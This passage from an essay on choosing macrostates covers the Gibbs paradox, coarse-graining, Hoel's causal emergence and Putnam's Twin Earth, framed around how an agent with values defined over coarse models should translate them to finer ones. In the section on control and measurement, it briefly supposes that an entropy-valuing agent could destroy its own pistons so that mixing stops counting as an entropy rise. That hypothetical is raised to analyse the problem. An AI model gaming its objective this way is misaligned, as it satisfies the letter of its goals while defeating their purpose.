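where W is the number of microstates in it (or its volume, if the phase space is continuous) and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. A microstate has an entropy only through the cell that contains it.

A row of six coins has 64 microstates. The table gives the entropy of two of them under three partitions.

| What defines the macrostate | Entropy of HHHTTT | Entropy of HTHTHT |
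|---|---|---|
| The number of heads | k ln 20 = 3.00k | k ln 20 = 3.00k |
| The number of heads among the first three coins and among the last three | k ln 1 = 0 | k ln 9 = 2.20k |
| The number of neighbouring pairs that differ | k ln 10 = 2.30k | k ln 2 = 0.69k |

An agent that preferred low entropy would be indifferent between the two rows under the first partition, choose HHHTTT under the second and choose HTHTHT under the third.

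### Two kinds of argon

In *The Gibbs Paradox*, Jaynes (1992) argues that two experimenters can assign different entropies to the same microstate without either being wrong. His example starts with a tank divided into equal halves by a diaphragm, each half containing one mole of gas at the same temperature and pressure. Removing the diaphragm lets the gases mix. If they are different gases, each spreads into twice its old volume, and the entropy rises by R ln 2 per mole, where R is the gas constant, for a total of about 11.5 J/K. The rise is the same however similar the gases are, unless they are identical, in which case it is zero. J. Willard Gibbs discussed this discontinuity in the 1870s, and it became known as the Gibbs paradox.

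Jaynes follows Gibbs in attributing the jump to what counts as undoing the mixing. Restoring two different gases to their original macrostate requires returning all of the first gas to the left and all of the second to the right, which leaves a change in the surroundings. With two portions of the same gas, putting the diaphragm back is enough, because no macroscopic measurement can distinguish the result from the starting point.

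He then imagines that argon consists of two kinds, A1 and A2, which no one today can tell apart by experiment. In the next century, chemists discover an element called Whifnium, in which A2 dissolves but A1 doesn't. A Whifnium piston therefore lets A2 through and holds A1 back. A piston made of another new element, Whafnium, does the opposite.

Suppose the left half of the tank contains pure A1 and the right half pure A2. A present-day experimenter would say that removing the diaphragm changes nothing, and would be right about every measurement available today. An experimenter with the new pistons would say that the entropy rises by 11.5 J/K, even if every atom followed the same path in both cases. The entropy difference corresponds to work that only the second experimenter can extract.

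1. Place a Whifnium piston beside the diaphragm, then remove the diaphragm. A2 passes through the piston until its pressure is the same on both sides. A1 can't pass, so it pushes the piston to the right.
2. Let the piston move slowly. A1 expands from half of the tank to the whole of it and does RT ln 2 of work, about 1,730 joules at a temperature T of 300 kelvin. Heat from the surroundings supplies the energy.
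3. To get work from A2 as well, add a Whafnium piston, which A2 pushes to the left. This yields another 1,730 joules.

The total, about 3,460 joules, equals the temperature times the entropy of mixing. The present-day experimenter, who lacks the pistons, can extract none of it.

If the present-day experimenter watched the pistons without knowing about the two argons, the second law would seem to fail. Heat would turn entirely into work, the entropy of the surroundings would fall by 11.5 J/K, and the argon would seem to end up as it began. The other experimenter calculates that the argon's entropy rises by the same amount, so the total is constant. A third experimenter, who knew that A2 is itself a mixture, could fool them both. Jaynes concludes that the second law should be limited to the claim that nobody can reproducibly lower the entropy by manipulating the quantities that define it. Someone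 who owns the pistons can still treat argon as one gas and correctly predict any experiment that doesn't use them.

Jaynes says that the discovery of isotopes came very close to this example and left textbooks confused about whether to count the entropy of mixing isotopes. McGlynn (2025), in a physics education journal, still recommends Jaynes's treatment of the paradox as logically consistent.

### Control and measurement

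Jaynes lets experimenters choose any macroscopic quantities that have reproducible relations to one another, but they must include every quantity they intend to control, or the entropy will give the wrong limit on work. He also describes entropy as a measure of human information. *Spontaneous irreversibility and objective thermalization in stochastic modifications of quantum theory* (2025) calls this view extreme because it implies that entropy and equilibrium are not properties of the system itself. Shalizi and Moore, in *What Is a Macrostate?*, object that this view implies an ice cube would melt if the observer became ignorant enough.

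This objection works against the claim that ignorance causes physical changes, but the argon example doesn't rely on that claim. The atoms move the same way whoever is watching. The example depends more on equipment than on knowledge, since someone who knew about both kinds of argon but could not separate them could not extract the work either.

Robertson and Prunkl (2023), in *Is Thermodynamics Subjective?*, accept that entropy depends on equipment but deny that this makes it subjective. In their version of the example, Alice can distinguish the two gases and Bob can't. Entropy limits the work someone can extract with a given list of operations, and Alice and Bob can agree on its value for each list. Similarly, in special relativity the time between two events depends on the frame of reference, but everyone agrees on its value in a given frame. Robertson and Prunkl find the same idea in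 James Clerk Maxwell's writings and in David Wallace's proposal to treat thermodynamics as a theory of control. Jha and Rodríguez-Warnier (2026), in *Thermodynamics is not subjective, but relational*, also argue that the apparent subjectivity comes from relations. They want to replace the subjective–objective division with a finer one that separates dependence on knowledge from dependence on means.

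An agent that based its values on such macrostates would still have a problem, because the macrostates would change with its equipment. Suppose it wants to keep entropy low, and the two kinds of argon are about to mix. It could prevent this, or it could destroy its pistons, after which the mixing would no longer count as an increase in entropy. Jaynes says that the second law holds only if we stick to the quantities we first chose, which rules out the second option, but the agent then needs a reason for choosing those quantities.

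An older tradition bases macrostates on what we can measure. Gibbs compared a spreading probability distribution to a drop of ink in water. A microscope would show thin threads of ink with the same total volume as the drop, but to the naked eye the water looks evenly blue. On this view, the cells should be as small as our instruments can resolve. *Coarse-grained quantum thermodynamics* (2025) compares coarse-graining to the limited resolution of a ruler.

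Robertson (2018), in *Asymmetry, Abstraction, and Autonomy*, argues that limited measurement precision is neither necessary nor sufficient to justify a partition. Physicists don't look up an instrument's resolution when they derive an equation for diffusion, and a better microscope is unlikely to change the partition they choose. The current values of quantities we can observe also may not be enough to predict their future values. *A Field Guide to Recent Work on the Foundations of Statistical Mechanics* (2008) adds that limits on observation don't explain why Boltzmann's method works when one coarse-grains positions and momenta but not energy.

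The size of the cells also affects when entropy rises, although the ink spreads at the same speed whatever cells we choose. According to *On the foundations of statistical mechanics* (2024), the coarse-grained entropy increases only after a delay, which grows with the logarithm of the precision. Each tenfold reduction in cell size therefore lengthens the delay by the same amount.

### Macrostates that predict their own future

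Shalizi and Moore start from the quantities that an observer can measure and wants to predict. If earlier values of these quantities improve the predictions, the macrostates leave something out. For example, the present position of a particle moving at constant velocity doesn't determine its next position, but its last two positions do, so the observer should add velocity to the description. In general, the observer groups together all histories that lead to the same predictions, which can also remove distinctions. The rod-shaped molecules in some liquid crystals are the same at both ends, so recording which end points up doesn't improve any prediction.

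The resulting macrostates form a Markov process, and no coarser set predicts the chosen quantities equally well. As with partition refinement, the result is unique only for a given starting point, which here is the choice of quantities. Shalizi and Moore accept this dependence. In their view, physics determines the right macrostates for each set of quantities but not which set to choose.

Robertson proposes a similar criterion, which she calls autonomy. A coarse-graining keeps the relevant part of a probability distribution over microstates and discards the rest. She considers it justified if the relevant part evolves independently of what is discarded. The centre of mass of Cambridge's population probably fails this test, because predicting its movement requires following individual people. *Understanding probability and irreversibility in the Mori-Zwanzig projection operator formalism*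 (2021) observes that physicists already use this criterion. Robertson argues that the criterion makes statistical mechanics no more dependent on human beings than other physical theories are, because we can't decide by fiat which variables are autonomous.

However, one system can have several autonomous descriptions. The trivial case is a partition with a single cell, which correctly predicts that the system will stay in that cell. Shalizi and Moore rule this case out through their starting quantities, but they also give a more serious one. One can describe many fluids either by totals, such as energy and volume, or by the density at each place. Both kinds of theory have passed many tests, and the partition by local density is much finer.

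When the diaphragm between the two kinds of argon is removed, the total argon density stays uniform, while the separate densities of A1 and A2 spread out according to the laws of diffusion. Each description is enough to predict its own future, so autonomy doesn't determine whether the entropy has risen.

Shalizi and Moore also compare descriptions by *predictive efficiency*, the share of the information in a state that helps to predict the future. For a cubic centimetre of argon, specifying the internal energy takes 33.3 bits, of which 28.9 help to predict the energy a millisecond later. That gives an efficiency of 0.87, compared with about 0.5 for the microstates over a nanosecond. However, the comparison depends on the time steps. Any quantity that varies between systems but never changes within one also has an efficiency of 1, even if nobody cares about it.

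The claim that physics picks out a partition is more plausible in ordinary cases. *What is nonequilibrium?* (2026) says that there is often a more or less unique "physical" coarse-graining that leads to a consistent thermodynamics. The variables in such a coarse-graining typically obey first-order differential equations, so their present values determine how fast they change. Even then, the right variables can depend on the timescale of interest. *Definitions and Evolutions of Statistical Entropy for Hamiltonian Systems* (2017) recommends including the quantities that don't reach equilibrium within the period we can observe. Glass, for example, is brittle under sudden stress but flows like a liquid when the stress is applied very slowly.

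Robertson (2021) points out in *Autonomy generalised; or, Why doesn’t physics matter more?* that autonomy also comes in degrees. An agent looking for autonomous macrostates would therefore need to decide how much autonomy is enough, just as approximate lumping requires a choice of tolerance.

### Laws for typical microstates

Thermodynamic macrostates don't give exact maps, because their laws fail for some microstates. Suppose a drop of ink has spread halfway through a glass of water, and the velocity of every molecule is then reversed. The ink's density at each point stays the same, so a macrostate defined by density doesn't change. But the molecules now retrace their paths, and the ink gathers back into a drop instead of spreading further. The original and reversed microstates start in the same cell of the partition but go to different cells, so the partition isn't lumpable.

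The exceptions are extremely rare for a simple reason. As the microstates in a region of phase space evolve, the region changes shape but keeps its volume. The microstates that will turn into a drop therefore can't take up more volume than the drop's own macrostate, which is tiny compared with the macrostates in which the ink is spread out. Jaynes gives a sense of the scale. Even an entropy difference worth one microcalorie of heat at room temperature makes the larger macrostate about e to the power of 10¹⁵ times bigger. (He prints 10¹⁶, but his own numbers give 10¹⁵.)

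An isolated system will also return close to its starting point given enough time, so no macroscopic law of this kind holds forever. Experimenters can produce exceptions on purpose. In Erwin Hahn's spin-echo experiment of 1950, atomic spins in a magnetic field gradually got out of step, and a radio pulse then made them realign and emit a signal. A description that discarded the correlations between the spins would not have predicted the echo. An agent can therefore rely on macrostates for a glass of water that it leaves alone, but not for a system that someone has prepared by controlling its microscopic details.

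Robertson's condition for success is that two calculations agree. One coarse-grains the distribution after every short step, and the other follows the microstates throughout and coarse-grains only at the end. They agree for only some initial distributions. This resembles weak lumpability, which also requires only a suitable initial distribution. Wallace suggests that they agree for *simple* distributions, meaning those that one can specify briefly without describing them as the result of an earlier process. The requirement not to refer to an earlier process excludes the reversed ink.

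The laws of motion work equally well forwards and backwards in time, so the microstate-counting argument that the ink will probably be more spread out later also implies that it was probably more spread out earlier. Many physicists and philosophers avoid this conclusion by adding a *past hypothesis*, which says the universe began in a macrostate of very low entropy. *Topics on Foundations of Physics* (2026) objects that such a basic assumption shouldn't rely on macrostates, because we define them by quantities that are useful to large creatures like us.

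Carlo Rovelli accepts that entropy depends on the observer, and uses this to replace the hypothesis that the universe began in a special state. In *Is Time's Arrow Perspectival?* (2015), he suggests that the early universe may have been in an ordinary microstate, whose entropy was low only relative to the variables through which we interact with the world. This low entropy would be like the daily rotation of the sky, which is real but comes from our position on a spinning planet. We aren't free to choose these variables because, as *Why do we remember the past and not the future?* (2014) explains, they depend on how a system is physically coupled to its surroundings. Rovelli conjectures that every sufficiently complex system has some part whose interactions define a coarse-graining under which entropy increases.

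*The layers that build up the notion of time* (2021) calls the proposal speculative. If other parts of the universe could interact with the rest through different variables, the proposal has to explain why everyone we know of agrees about which direction is the future. *Space time and the passage of time* (2012) raises this problem for any local account of time's direction when discussing Rovelli's earlier work. Rovelli could reply that anyone we can communicate with probably interacts with the world much as we do.

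His restriction to actual interactions is essential, because if any partition were allowed, the conjecture would be as easy to satisfy as Putnam's conditions for implementing an automaton. *Unification of observational entropy with maximum entropy principles* (2025) notes that even for a state that looks completely disordered, some measurement would reveal a low entropy.

### Choosing macrostates for a purpose

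Once an agent has specified what it wants to predict or do, physics often determines which macrostates it needs. Suppose the agent has a tank with A1 on the left and A2 on the right, and has just learned that there are two kinds of argon. It can ignore the difference if it wants to know whether the tank will burst. But if it wants to extract work and can build the pistons, it has to distinguish the two kinds, or it may remove the diaphragm and waste 3,460 joules of available work.

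The answer is less clear if the agent's utility function is defined on entropy itself. In its old model, removing the diaphragm left the entropy of the argon unchanged. In the new model, the agent can keep the old macrostates, which make the mixing harmless, or adopt finer ones, which make it bad. If the agent valued low entropy only as a source of work, it should adopt the finer macrostates. But if it valued low entropy for its own sake, the success of both descriptions gives it no reason to prefer either.

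It also can't settle the matter by always choosing the finest partition available. If every microstate has its own cell, W is always 1 and the entropy is always zero, as with the coins, so every state would be equally good.

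## Selecting a scale by effective information

In each of these cases, someone had to specify what the macrostates were for. Erik Hoel and his colleagues proposed a way to choose a partition from a system's dynamics alone. In their theory of *causal emergence*, they score every partition by how informative its causal relationships are and choose the one with the highest score. If this method always selected a single partition, an agent with several possible coarse models could use it to decide which one its values should refer to.

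The score is *effective information* (EI). An experimenter sets a system with n states to each state equally often and records which state comes next. EI is the mutual information between the two, meaning the number of bits that one reveals about the other. Let H be the entropy of a probability distribution in bits, −Σ p log₂ p, which is 0 for a certain outcome and log₂ n for n equally likely ones. Then

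EI = H(next state) − average H(next state, given the state set).

The experimenter intervenes instead of just observing because a correlation may not be causal. In an example from *A primer on causal emergence*, swimwear sales in June could predict air conditioner sales in July, although selling more swimwear wouldn't sell more air conditioners.

Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, divides EI into three factors:

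- determinism = 1 − average H(next state, given the state set) / log₂ n
- degeneracy = 1 − H(next state) / log₂ n
- EI = (determinism − degeneracy) × log₂ n

Determinism is 1 if every state has only one possible successor, and 0 if every state is equally likely to lead to any state. Degeneracy is 1 if all states lead to the same successor, and 0 if all successors are equally common overall. The factor log₂ n gives more detailed models a higher EI, other things being equal. A switch that controls a lamp has an EI of 1 bit, while a dial that sets a lamp to any of 256 levels has an EI of 8 bits, though both have determinism 1 and degeneracy 0.

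To score a coarser partition, the experimenter sets the system to each cell equally often and picks a microstate within the cell at random. In Hoel's four-state example, states 1, 2 and 3 move to 1, 2 or 3 with probability 1/3 each, and state 4 stays where it is. The table compares the four-state description with one that merges the first three states.

| | Four states | Two macrostates, {1, 2, 3} and {4} |
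|---|---|---|
| Determinism | 0.406 | 1 |
| Degeneracy | 0 | 0 |
| log₂ n | 2 | 1 |
| Effective information | 0.811 bits | 1 bit |

On the fine scale, all four next states are equally likely overall, so H(next state) is 2 bits. Once the current state is set, log₂ 3 bits of uncertainty remain three quarters of the time, or 1.189 bits on average, so EI is 0.811 bits. On the coarse scale, each macrostate always leads to itself, so EI is 1 bit. The merger halves log₂ n but more than doubles the determinism, which is why EI rises by 0.189 bits. Hoel calls such a rise causal emergence.

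He compares the coarse description to an error-correcting code. Suppose someone sends a message by setting the system's state, and a receiver reads the next state. A 12-bit message takes 6 steps if each of the four states stands for two bits, but the receiver can't tell states 1, 2 and 3 apart and will make many errors. With one bit per macrostate, the message takes 12 steps and arrives intact.

### Eighty-seven partitions with the same score

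More than one partition can have the highest score. For example, eight states might form two blocks, {1, 2, 3, 4} and {5, 6, 7, 8}, where each state moves to each of the four states in its own block with probability 1/4. The eight-state description has an EI of 3 − 2 = 1 bit. Merging each block into one macrostate also gives 1 bit.

No partition exceeds 1 bit, and a partition reaches 1 bit exactly when no cell contains microstates from both blocks and each block is divided into the same number of cells. To prove this, let U be the cell the experimenter sets, B the block containing the microstate picked from that cell, V the cell the system moves to, and I mutual information.

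1. The next microstate depends only on the current block, so V can reveal no more about U than B does. Therefore EI = I(U; V) ≤ I(U; B) ≤ H(B) ≤ 1.
2. I(U; B) equals H(B) only if each cell lies within one block. H(B) equals 1 only if the two blocks are equally likely. Since the experimenter sets every cell equally often, each block must then contain the same number of cells.
3. If a partition meets both conditions, V reveals B because the system never leaves its block, and EI is 1 bit.

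Four states can be divided into one, two, three or four groups in 1, 7, 6 and 1 ways, respectively. Both blocks need the same number of groups, so 1² + 7² + 6² + 1² = 87 of the 4,140 partitions have the top score.

All 87 partitions are lumpable, because the states in a block have identical transition probabilities, so requiring exact maps doesn't reduce the number. The 87 also don't form a single sequence from fine to coarse. One groups state 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, while another groups 1 with 3 and 2 with 4. Critics of the theory had suspected that ties between incompatible partitions were possible.

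Part of the result follows from a theorem that Hoel uses. In a sufficiently symmetric system, setting every microstate equally often transmits as much information as possible, so a coarser partition can equal the microscale's effective information but not exceed it.

### Causal Emergence 2.0

In *Now published*, Hoel concedes that the original mathematics had holes and flaws, and that the use of EI left some people unconvinced. *Causal Emergence 2.0* (Hoel, 2025) replaces EI with two simpler quantities. The *sufficiency* of a cause c for an effect e is the probability of e given c, and its *necessity* is 1 minus the probability of e when some other cause occurs instead.

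For example, in the four-state system, state 1 leads to state 2 with probability 1/3, so its sufficiency for that effect is 1/3. If the experimenter sets the system to one of the other three states at random, state 2 follows with probability 2/9, so the necessity of state 1 is 1 − 2/9 = 7/9. After the merger, each macrostate is fully sufficient and fully necessary for its successor. Hoel makes the same point with a thermostat that reads 20°C. The temperature of the room was necessary for that reading, but the exact arrangement of the particles was not, because many other arrangements would have produced it.

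Hoel calls a partition together with its dynamics a scale. Determinism generalizes sufficiency, and 1 − degeneracy generalizes necessity. Adding the two and subtracting 1 gives each scale a score between 0 and 1, equal to EI divided by log₂ n. *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023) reports that researchers had already used this ratio to compare scales of different sizes, but Hoel now bases the theory on it and no longer rewards detail.

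The new theory also looks at more than one scale:

1. Discard every partition whose coarse dynamics misstate where the system goes. The test starts the system in every microstate and compares the fine and coarse predictions over five steps, which amounts to requiring lumpability.
2. Find the partition with the highest score. If several tie, take the one with the most states.
3. Choose the longest path from the microscale to that partition, merging cells along the way.
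4. Credit each scale on the path with the amount by which it raises the score.

The *emergent complexity* is the entropy of these gains after each is divided by their total. It is low if one merger produces nearly all the improvement and high if many contribute. Hoel compares two eight-state systems that each reduce to two macrostates of four microstates. In the first, all four microstates in a macrostate behave identically, most of the gain comes at the last merger, and the emergent complexity is 1.67 bits. In the second, one microstate in each macrostate behaves differently from the rest, so more of the gain comes earlier on the path and the emergent complexity is 2.07 bits.

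The normalized score breaks the 87-way tie. No partition of the two-block system has an EI above 1 bit, so a partition with m cells scores at most 1/log₂ m. Only the partition into the two blocks scores 1, while the microscale scores 1/3. (A single-cell partition has no score, because log₂ 1 is zero.) Hoel uses a system with the same structure to argue that EI misses cases of emergence.

He then gradually raises the probability that each state stays where it is. Suppose each state stays with probability 0.625 and moves to each of the other three in its block with probability 0.125. The microscale now has an EI of 1.45 bits, against 1 bit for the two blocks, so selecting by EI gives the eight-state model. The normalized scores are 0.48 and 1, so the new theory selects the two-block model. An agent that wanted to choose its coarse model from the dynamics would first have to choose between these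 scores, and the dynamics don't determine whether a score should reward detail.

If a system never changes state, every partition with at least two cells scores 1, and Hoel's rule for ties selects the microscale. The rule gives a unique answer whenever the highest score is 1. If two partitions score 1, their dynamics are perfectly reliable and one-to-one, and so are the dynamics of the partition that makes every distinction that either makes. One partition with that score is therefore finer than all the others.

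Even when the endpoint is unique, the path to it may not be. The table shows the normalized score along two paths through the original two-block system. The first path alternates between the blocks as it merges states, and the second finishes one block before starting the other.

| Number of states left | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating between the blocks | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 1 |
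| Finishing one block first | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.58 | 1 |

Both paths pass the consistency test and have the maximum length, so Hoel's rules allow either. On the alternating path, every merger raises the score. On the other path, merging the last two groups of the first block lowers it. The credit a scale receives, and the emergent complexity of the system, therefore depend on a choice the theory leaves open. Hoel acknowledges that relying on a single chosen path is a limitation, and suggests that later work could divide the credit over all partitions at once.

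### Scoring every path

Jansma and Hoel (2025), in *Engineering Emergence*, take up that suggestion. They credit each partition only with the amount by which its score exceeds the best score among the finer partitions whose cells can be merged to form it. The partitions with positive credit form the system's *emergent hierarchy*. In a system with five states (a source, a cycle of two and two sinks), only 5 of the 52 partitions have positive credit, and the one that separates source, cycle and sinks has the most. Jansma and Hoel can also design systems in which only one macroscale has positive credit.

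The two-block system has a much larger hierarchy. If any positive improvement counts, 211 of the 225 partitions that don't mix the blocks improve on everything finer. The partition into two blocks gets the most credit, 0.42, followed by the microscale with 0.33. Jansma and Hoel would call this system "top-heavy". The hierarchy still describes the system's structure well, but it ranks many scales instead of selecting one.

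They also drop the consistency test, reporting that it made no significant difference to their results, but it can matter a great deal in small examples. Suppose states 1 and 3 never change, while state 2 leads to either of them with probability 1/2. The three-state description scores 0.42, and merging state 2 with either 1 or 3 raises the score to 0.55. Neither merger is lumpable, so the consistency test would discard both, but without it both belong to the hierarchy with equal credit.

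This is the same problem as the middle position in de Blanc's corridor. If an agent's old model had only a left state and a right state, and the agent valued the left one, state 2 is worth 1 under one merger and 0 under the other. Hoel's rule for ties doesn't help, because both partitions have two cells.

### Uniform interventions

Much of the criticism of the theory concerns the rule that the experimenter sets every state equally often. In the four-state example, this rule produces the entire gain in EI, because following it means running a different experiment on the coarse description than on the detailed one. Setting each macrostate half of the time means setting states 1, 2 and 3 one sixth of the time each, and state 4 half of the time. If the experimenter keeps those frequencies but records all four states, the mutual information is again exactly 1 bit.

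In *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn't)*, Aaronson sarcastically credits Hoel and others with the "amazing discovery" that scientific reductionism is false. A reductionist can accept the whole calculation, since the four-state model correctly predicts the results of both experiments. In *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns*, Dewhurst (2020) asks whether causal emergence is really causal or emergent, and defends an epistemic reading, on which it concerns what investigators can learn by intervening at different levels.

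In 2016 Hoel suggested in reply that nature may intervene on a system with frequencies that match some macroscale. This may be true of some systems, but then their right scale depends on their surroundings as well as their own dynamics. In 2025 he argued that each scale needs its own interventions, because nobody who tests a light switch weights its two positions by the number of atoms involved. This is a good reason not to weight states by counting microstates, but it doesn't show that equal weights are correct.

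Hoel's strongest reply is that the result doesn't depend on EI. *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022) tested more than a dozen measures from different fields on a simple model and found that all could be higher at the macroscale when transitions were very uncertain, with EI the most conservative. Hoel adds that the new theory can detect gains even when the macroscale inherits its frequencies from the microscale.

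The four-state example confirms this last claim and shows where the gain comes from. With matching frequencies, both descriptions carry 1 bit, but the normalized score divides by log₂ 4 for the fine one and by log₂ 2 for the coarse one, which gives 0.5 and 1. In general, merging states can't increase the mutual information between causes and effects if the interventions stay the same, so any remaining gain in the score based on determinism and degeneracy must come from dividing by a smaller number. Someone who thinks a model should get credit for its detail has no reason to accept that division.

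### Averages over different effects

Another objection is that the experimenter sets a macrostate by picking one of its microstates at random, so the macrostate's effect is an average even if its microstates have very different effects. Critics compare this to fixing the mix of LDL and HDL when estimating the effect of total cholesterol.

For example, a machine that wears out can be new, worn or broken. A new machine is always worn after one step, a worn machine breaks with probability 0.2 and otherwise stays worn, and a broken machine stays broken. The three-state description has an EI of 0.730 bits. Merging "new" and "worn" into "working" raises the EI to 0.758 bits, the highest of any partition. The coarse model then predicts that a working machine breaks with probability 0.1, which is wrong for both new and worn machines.

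The error doesn't average out over time either. Applying the coarse model twice gives a working machine a probability of 1 − 0.9² = 0.19 of breaking within two steps. Calculating the two-step probability separately for each kind of machine gives 0.20 for a new one and 0.36 for a worn one, which average to 0.28. The results differ because the machines that survive the first step are all worn, while the coarse model uses an equal mixture at every step. Coarse-graining and running the dynamics forward therefore don't commute. In some other systems, the order of the two operations also affects which states the method merges.

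The consistency test in Causal Emergence 2.0 answers this objection by discarding the merger, which leaves the three-state description with the highest score. Jansma and Hoel's version of the theory leaves out the test, although they say that earlier mathematical criticisms no longer apply to the new theory. Without the test, the merged description of the machine scores 0.76 and the fine one 0.46, so the misleading scale is selected again. An agent that used the theory should therefore keep the test.

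### When only one state in a block matters

Suppose an agent values only state 1 of the two-block system. Causal Emergence 2.0 selects the two blocks as the coarse model, so states 1 to 4 share a single utility. If the agent uses the average, each is worth 1/4.

This does not make the agent's predictions worse, because the future is the same from every state in a block. But the present states differ, and the agent would no longer care which one it was in. If it could freeze the system in state 1 or state 2, it would be indifferent between a permanent utility of 1 and a permanent utility of 0. Adding the freezing action to the dynamics would reveal the difference between the states, but Hoel's formulas score only one set of transition probabilities at a time.

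The original theory does no better, since 87 partitions tie for the highest EI. The choice among them matters for value because 26 give state 1 its own cell and the other 61 merge it with worthless states.

The agent needs the partition {1}, {2, 3, 4} and {5, 6, 7, 8}, which partition refinement produces if it starts by separating the valued state from the rest. Yet the EI of this partition is only 0.918 bits, because one block has two cells and the other has one. Its normalized score is 0.58, compared with 1 for the two-block partition. To reach 1 bit without merging state 1 with anything, the agent would also have to split the other block in two, for example into {5} and {6, 7, 8}, a distinction it has no use for.

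*Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026), which treats Hoel's theory as a special case, requires a usable coarse-graining not only to reproduce the dynamics but also to have macrostates that substitute well enough for the microstates they summarize. Whether a block can substitute for state 1 depends on what the agent wants from it, so this condition can protect the agent's values only if someone includes them in the standard for "well enough".

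Jansma and Hoel's hierarchy contains the partition the agent needs, which isolates state 1, but it gives the same score to the partition that isolates state 2. Any score based only on transition probabilities must do the same, because swapping states 1 and 2 leaves those probabilities unchanged.

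## Kind terms and hidden microstructure: water and jade

An agent's past classifications are also evidence about what its old categories cover. The agent has called many things water, and a new map should classify them as water too. Philosophers of language disagree about whether such uses also determine whether the word applies to things nobody had encountered when it came into use. In the 1970s Hilary Putnam and Saul Kripke argued that they often do, because people use a word like "water" to pick out a substance, whatever its hidden composition turns out to be.

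### Twin Earth

Putnam argued in *Meaning and reference* (1973) that two common assumptions about meaning can't both be true. One is that knowing a word's meaning is just a matter of being in a certain psychological state. The other is that a word's meaning determines its extension, the set of things it applies to. He developed the argument in *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975).

1. Somewhere there is a planet, Twin Earth, that is just like ours except that the liquid in its lakes and taps isn't H₂O. Its chemical formula is long and complicated, and Putnam abbreviates it as XYZ. At normal temperatures and pressures, nobody can distinguish XYZ from H₂O without chemical analysis.
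2. In 1750, no chemist on either planet knows what the local liquid consists of. Oscar on Earth and his double on Twin Earth have the same thoughts and feelings when they say "water". (Human bodies are mostly H₂O, so the two can't be exact physical duplicates, but the argument only needs their minds to be alike.)
3. Oscar's word applies to H₂O and not to XYZ, while his double's word applies to XYZ and not to H₂O.
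4. The two men are therefore in the same psychological state, but their words have different extensions. If knowing a meaning is a psychological state, meaning doesn't determine extension.

The argument depends on step 3, which Putnam supports by imagining a spaceship from Earth. Its crew at first suppose that "water" means the same on both planets, then correct themselves when they discover XYZ. Someone who would call XYZ a second kind of water can reject step 3, and with it the conclusion.

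Putnam argues that people fix the reference of "water" by pointing at samples. The word then applies to anything that is the same liquid as most of those samples. "Most" allows for mistakes, so "water" doesn't apply to gin even if someone once pointed at a glass of it.

Kripke gave a parallel account in *Naming and Necessity* (1980). Someone names a kind from samples, and later speakers inherit the reference by intending to use the word as others do, even if they can't describe the kind correctly. If gold is the element with 79 protons, then iron pyrite isn't gold, even though it looks like gold. In many causal theories of this sort, later encounters with samples also help fix the reference. *Testing the Reference of Biological Kind Terms* (2021) calls these encounters groundings.

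### Two rules for a new liquid

Twin Earth becomes a translation problem if a single agent discovers XYZ. Suppose the agent's coarse model contains lakes of water, its fine model describes molecules, and every lake it has seen contains H₂O. It could extend its category of water in two ways. Under a *structural rule*, a liquid is water if it has the same microstructure as the liquid in those lakes. Under a *role rule*, a liquid is water if it does what water does in the coarse model, such as filling lakes, quenching thirst and boiling at 100°C.

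Two-dimensional semantics can express the difference exactly. It treats a term's extension as a function E(a, w) of two worlds, where a is the world the samples come from and w is the world containing the things to classify.

- Structural rule: E(a, w) contains everything in w with the same microstructure as the liquid that plays the water role in a.
- Role rule: E(a, w) contains everything in w that plays the water role in w.

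| Rule | Liquid in the samples | A lake of H₂O in a world where H₂O plays the role | A lake of XYZ in a world where XYZ plays the role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | H₂O | Water | Not water |
| Structural | XYZ | Not water | Water |
| Role | H₂O | Water | Water |
| Role | XYZ | Water | Water |

Putnam draws the same contrast by imagining that he points at a glass and says "this is water" in two possible worlds, one where the glass contains H₂O and one where it contains XYZ. He holds that water is H₂O in every world, and that the word "water" has a different meaning for speakers in the XYZ world. He rejects the alternative view that the word has the same meaning in both worlds but applies to a different liquid in each.

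The two rules agree whenever the samples and the new liquid come from the same world. Philosophers call this part of the function, E(w, w), the term's *primary intension*. It explains how we can imagine discovering that the liquid in our rivers isn't H₂O, a possibility that *To what do psychiatric diagnoses refer?* cites as one motivation for the framework. The *secondary intension* sets a to the actual world and lets w vary, and under the structural rule it always picks out H₂O.

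The two rules agree on everything the agent classified before its discovery, so its past classifications fit both. Suppose it values the number of lakes of water, and someone offers to replace its only lake of H₂O with two lakes of XYZ, which would work just as well. The number of valued lakes would fall from one to zero under the structural rule but rise to two under the role rule.

Predictive fit favours the role rule. XYZ behaves as the coarse model predicts water will, and the model may have no other liquid that does. The structural rule could then leave XYZ without a suitable coarse state, just as a map that excluded carbon-13 from carbon left those atoms without one. The case for the structural rule has to rest on something other than the coarse model's predictions, such as evidence that the agent meant water to be defined by its hidden structure.

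### What counts as the same substance

The structural rule also needs a definition of "same microstructure", and the samples don't supply one. The contents of a glass are a sample of water, but also of a liquid, an oxide and a hydrogen compound. Philosophers call this the *qua problem*. The philosopher Jussi Haukioja discusses an argument by Nathan Salmon that shows where the definition enters. A simplified version has three premises.

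1. Something is water if and only if it is a sample of the same substance as this.
2. This has the chemical structure H₂O.
3. Being a sample of the same substance consists in having the same chemical structure.

It follows that every sample of water has the structure H₂O. The first premise can come from the theory of reference, if we set aside the qua problem, and the second comes from chemistry. The third is a separate assumption about what substances are. Haukioja reports that causal theorists mostly agree the argument needs some such assumption.

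Even with the third premise, "same chemical structure" could mean several things. Heavy water, D₂O, contains deuterium, a hydrogen isotope with one neutron. It freezes at 3.8°C and is toxic to mammals in large amounts. *Is H20 a Liquid* (2023) notes that people often count it as a kind of water, and that even "pure" water usually contains traces of deuterium and tritium. If sameness required identical proportions of isotopes, polar snow and seawater would be different substances, because the snow contains less deuterium.

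Pure water doesn't consist only of H₂O molecules either. Occasionally one molecule passes a hydrogen nucleus to another, producing the ions H₃O⁺ and OH⁻. At room temperature there are about two of each for every billion molecules, and they keep forming and recombining. These ions let pure water conduct a little electricity, so a liquid of only intact molecules would behave differently from the water we know.

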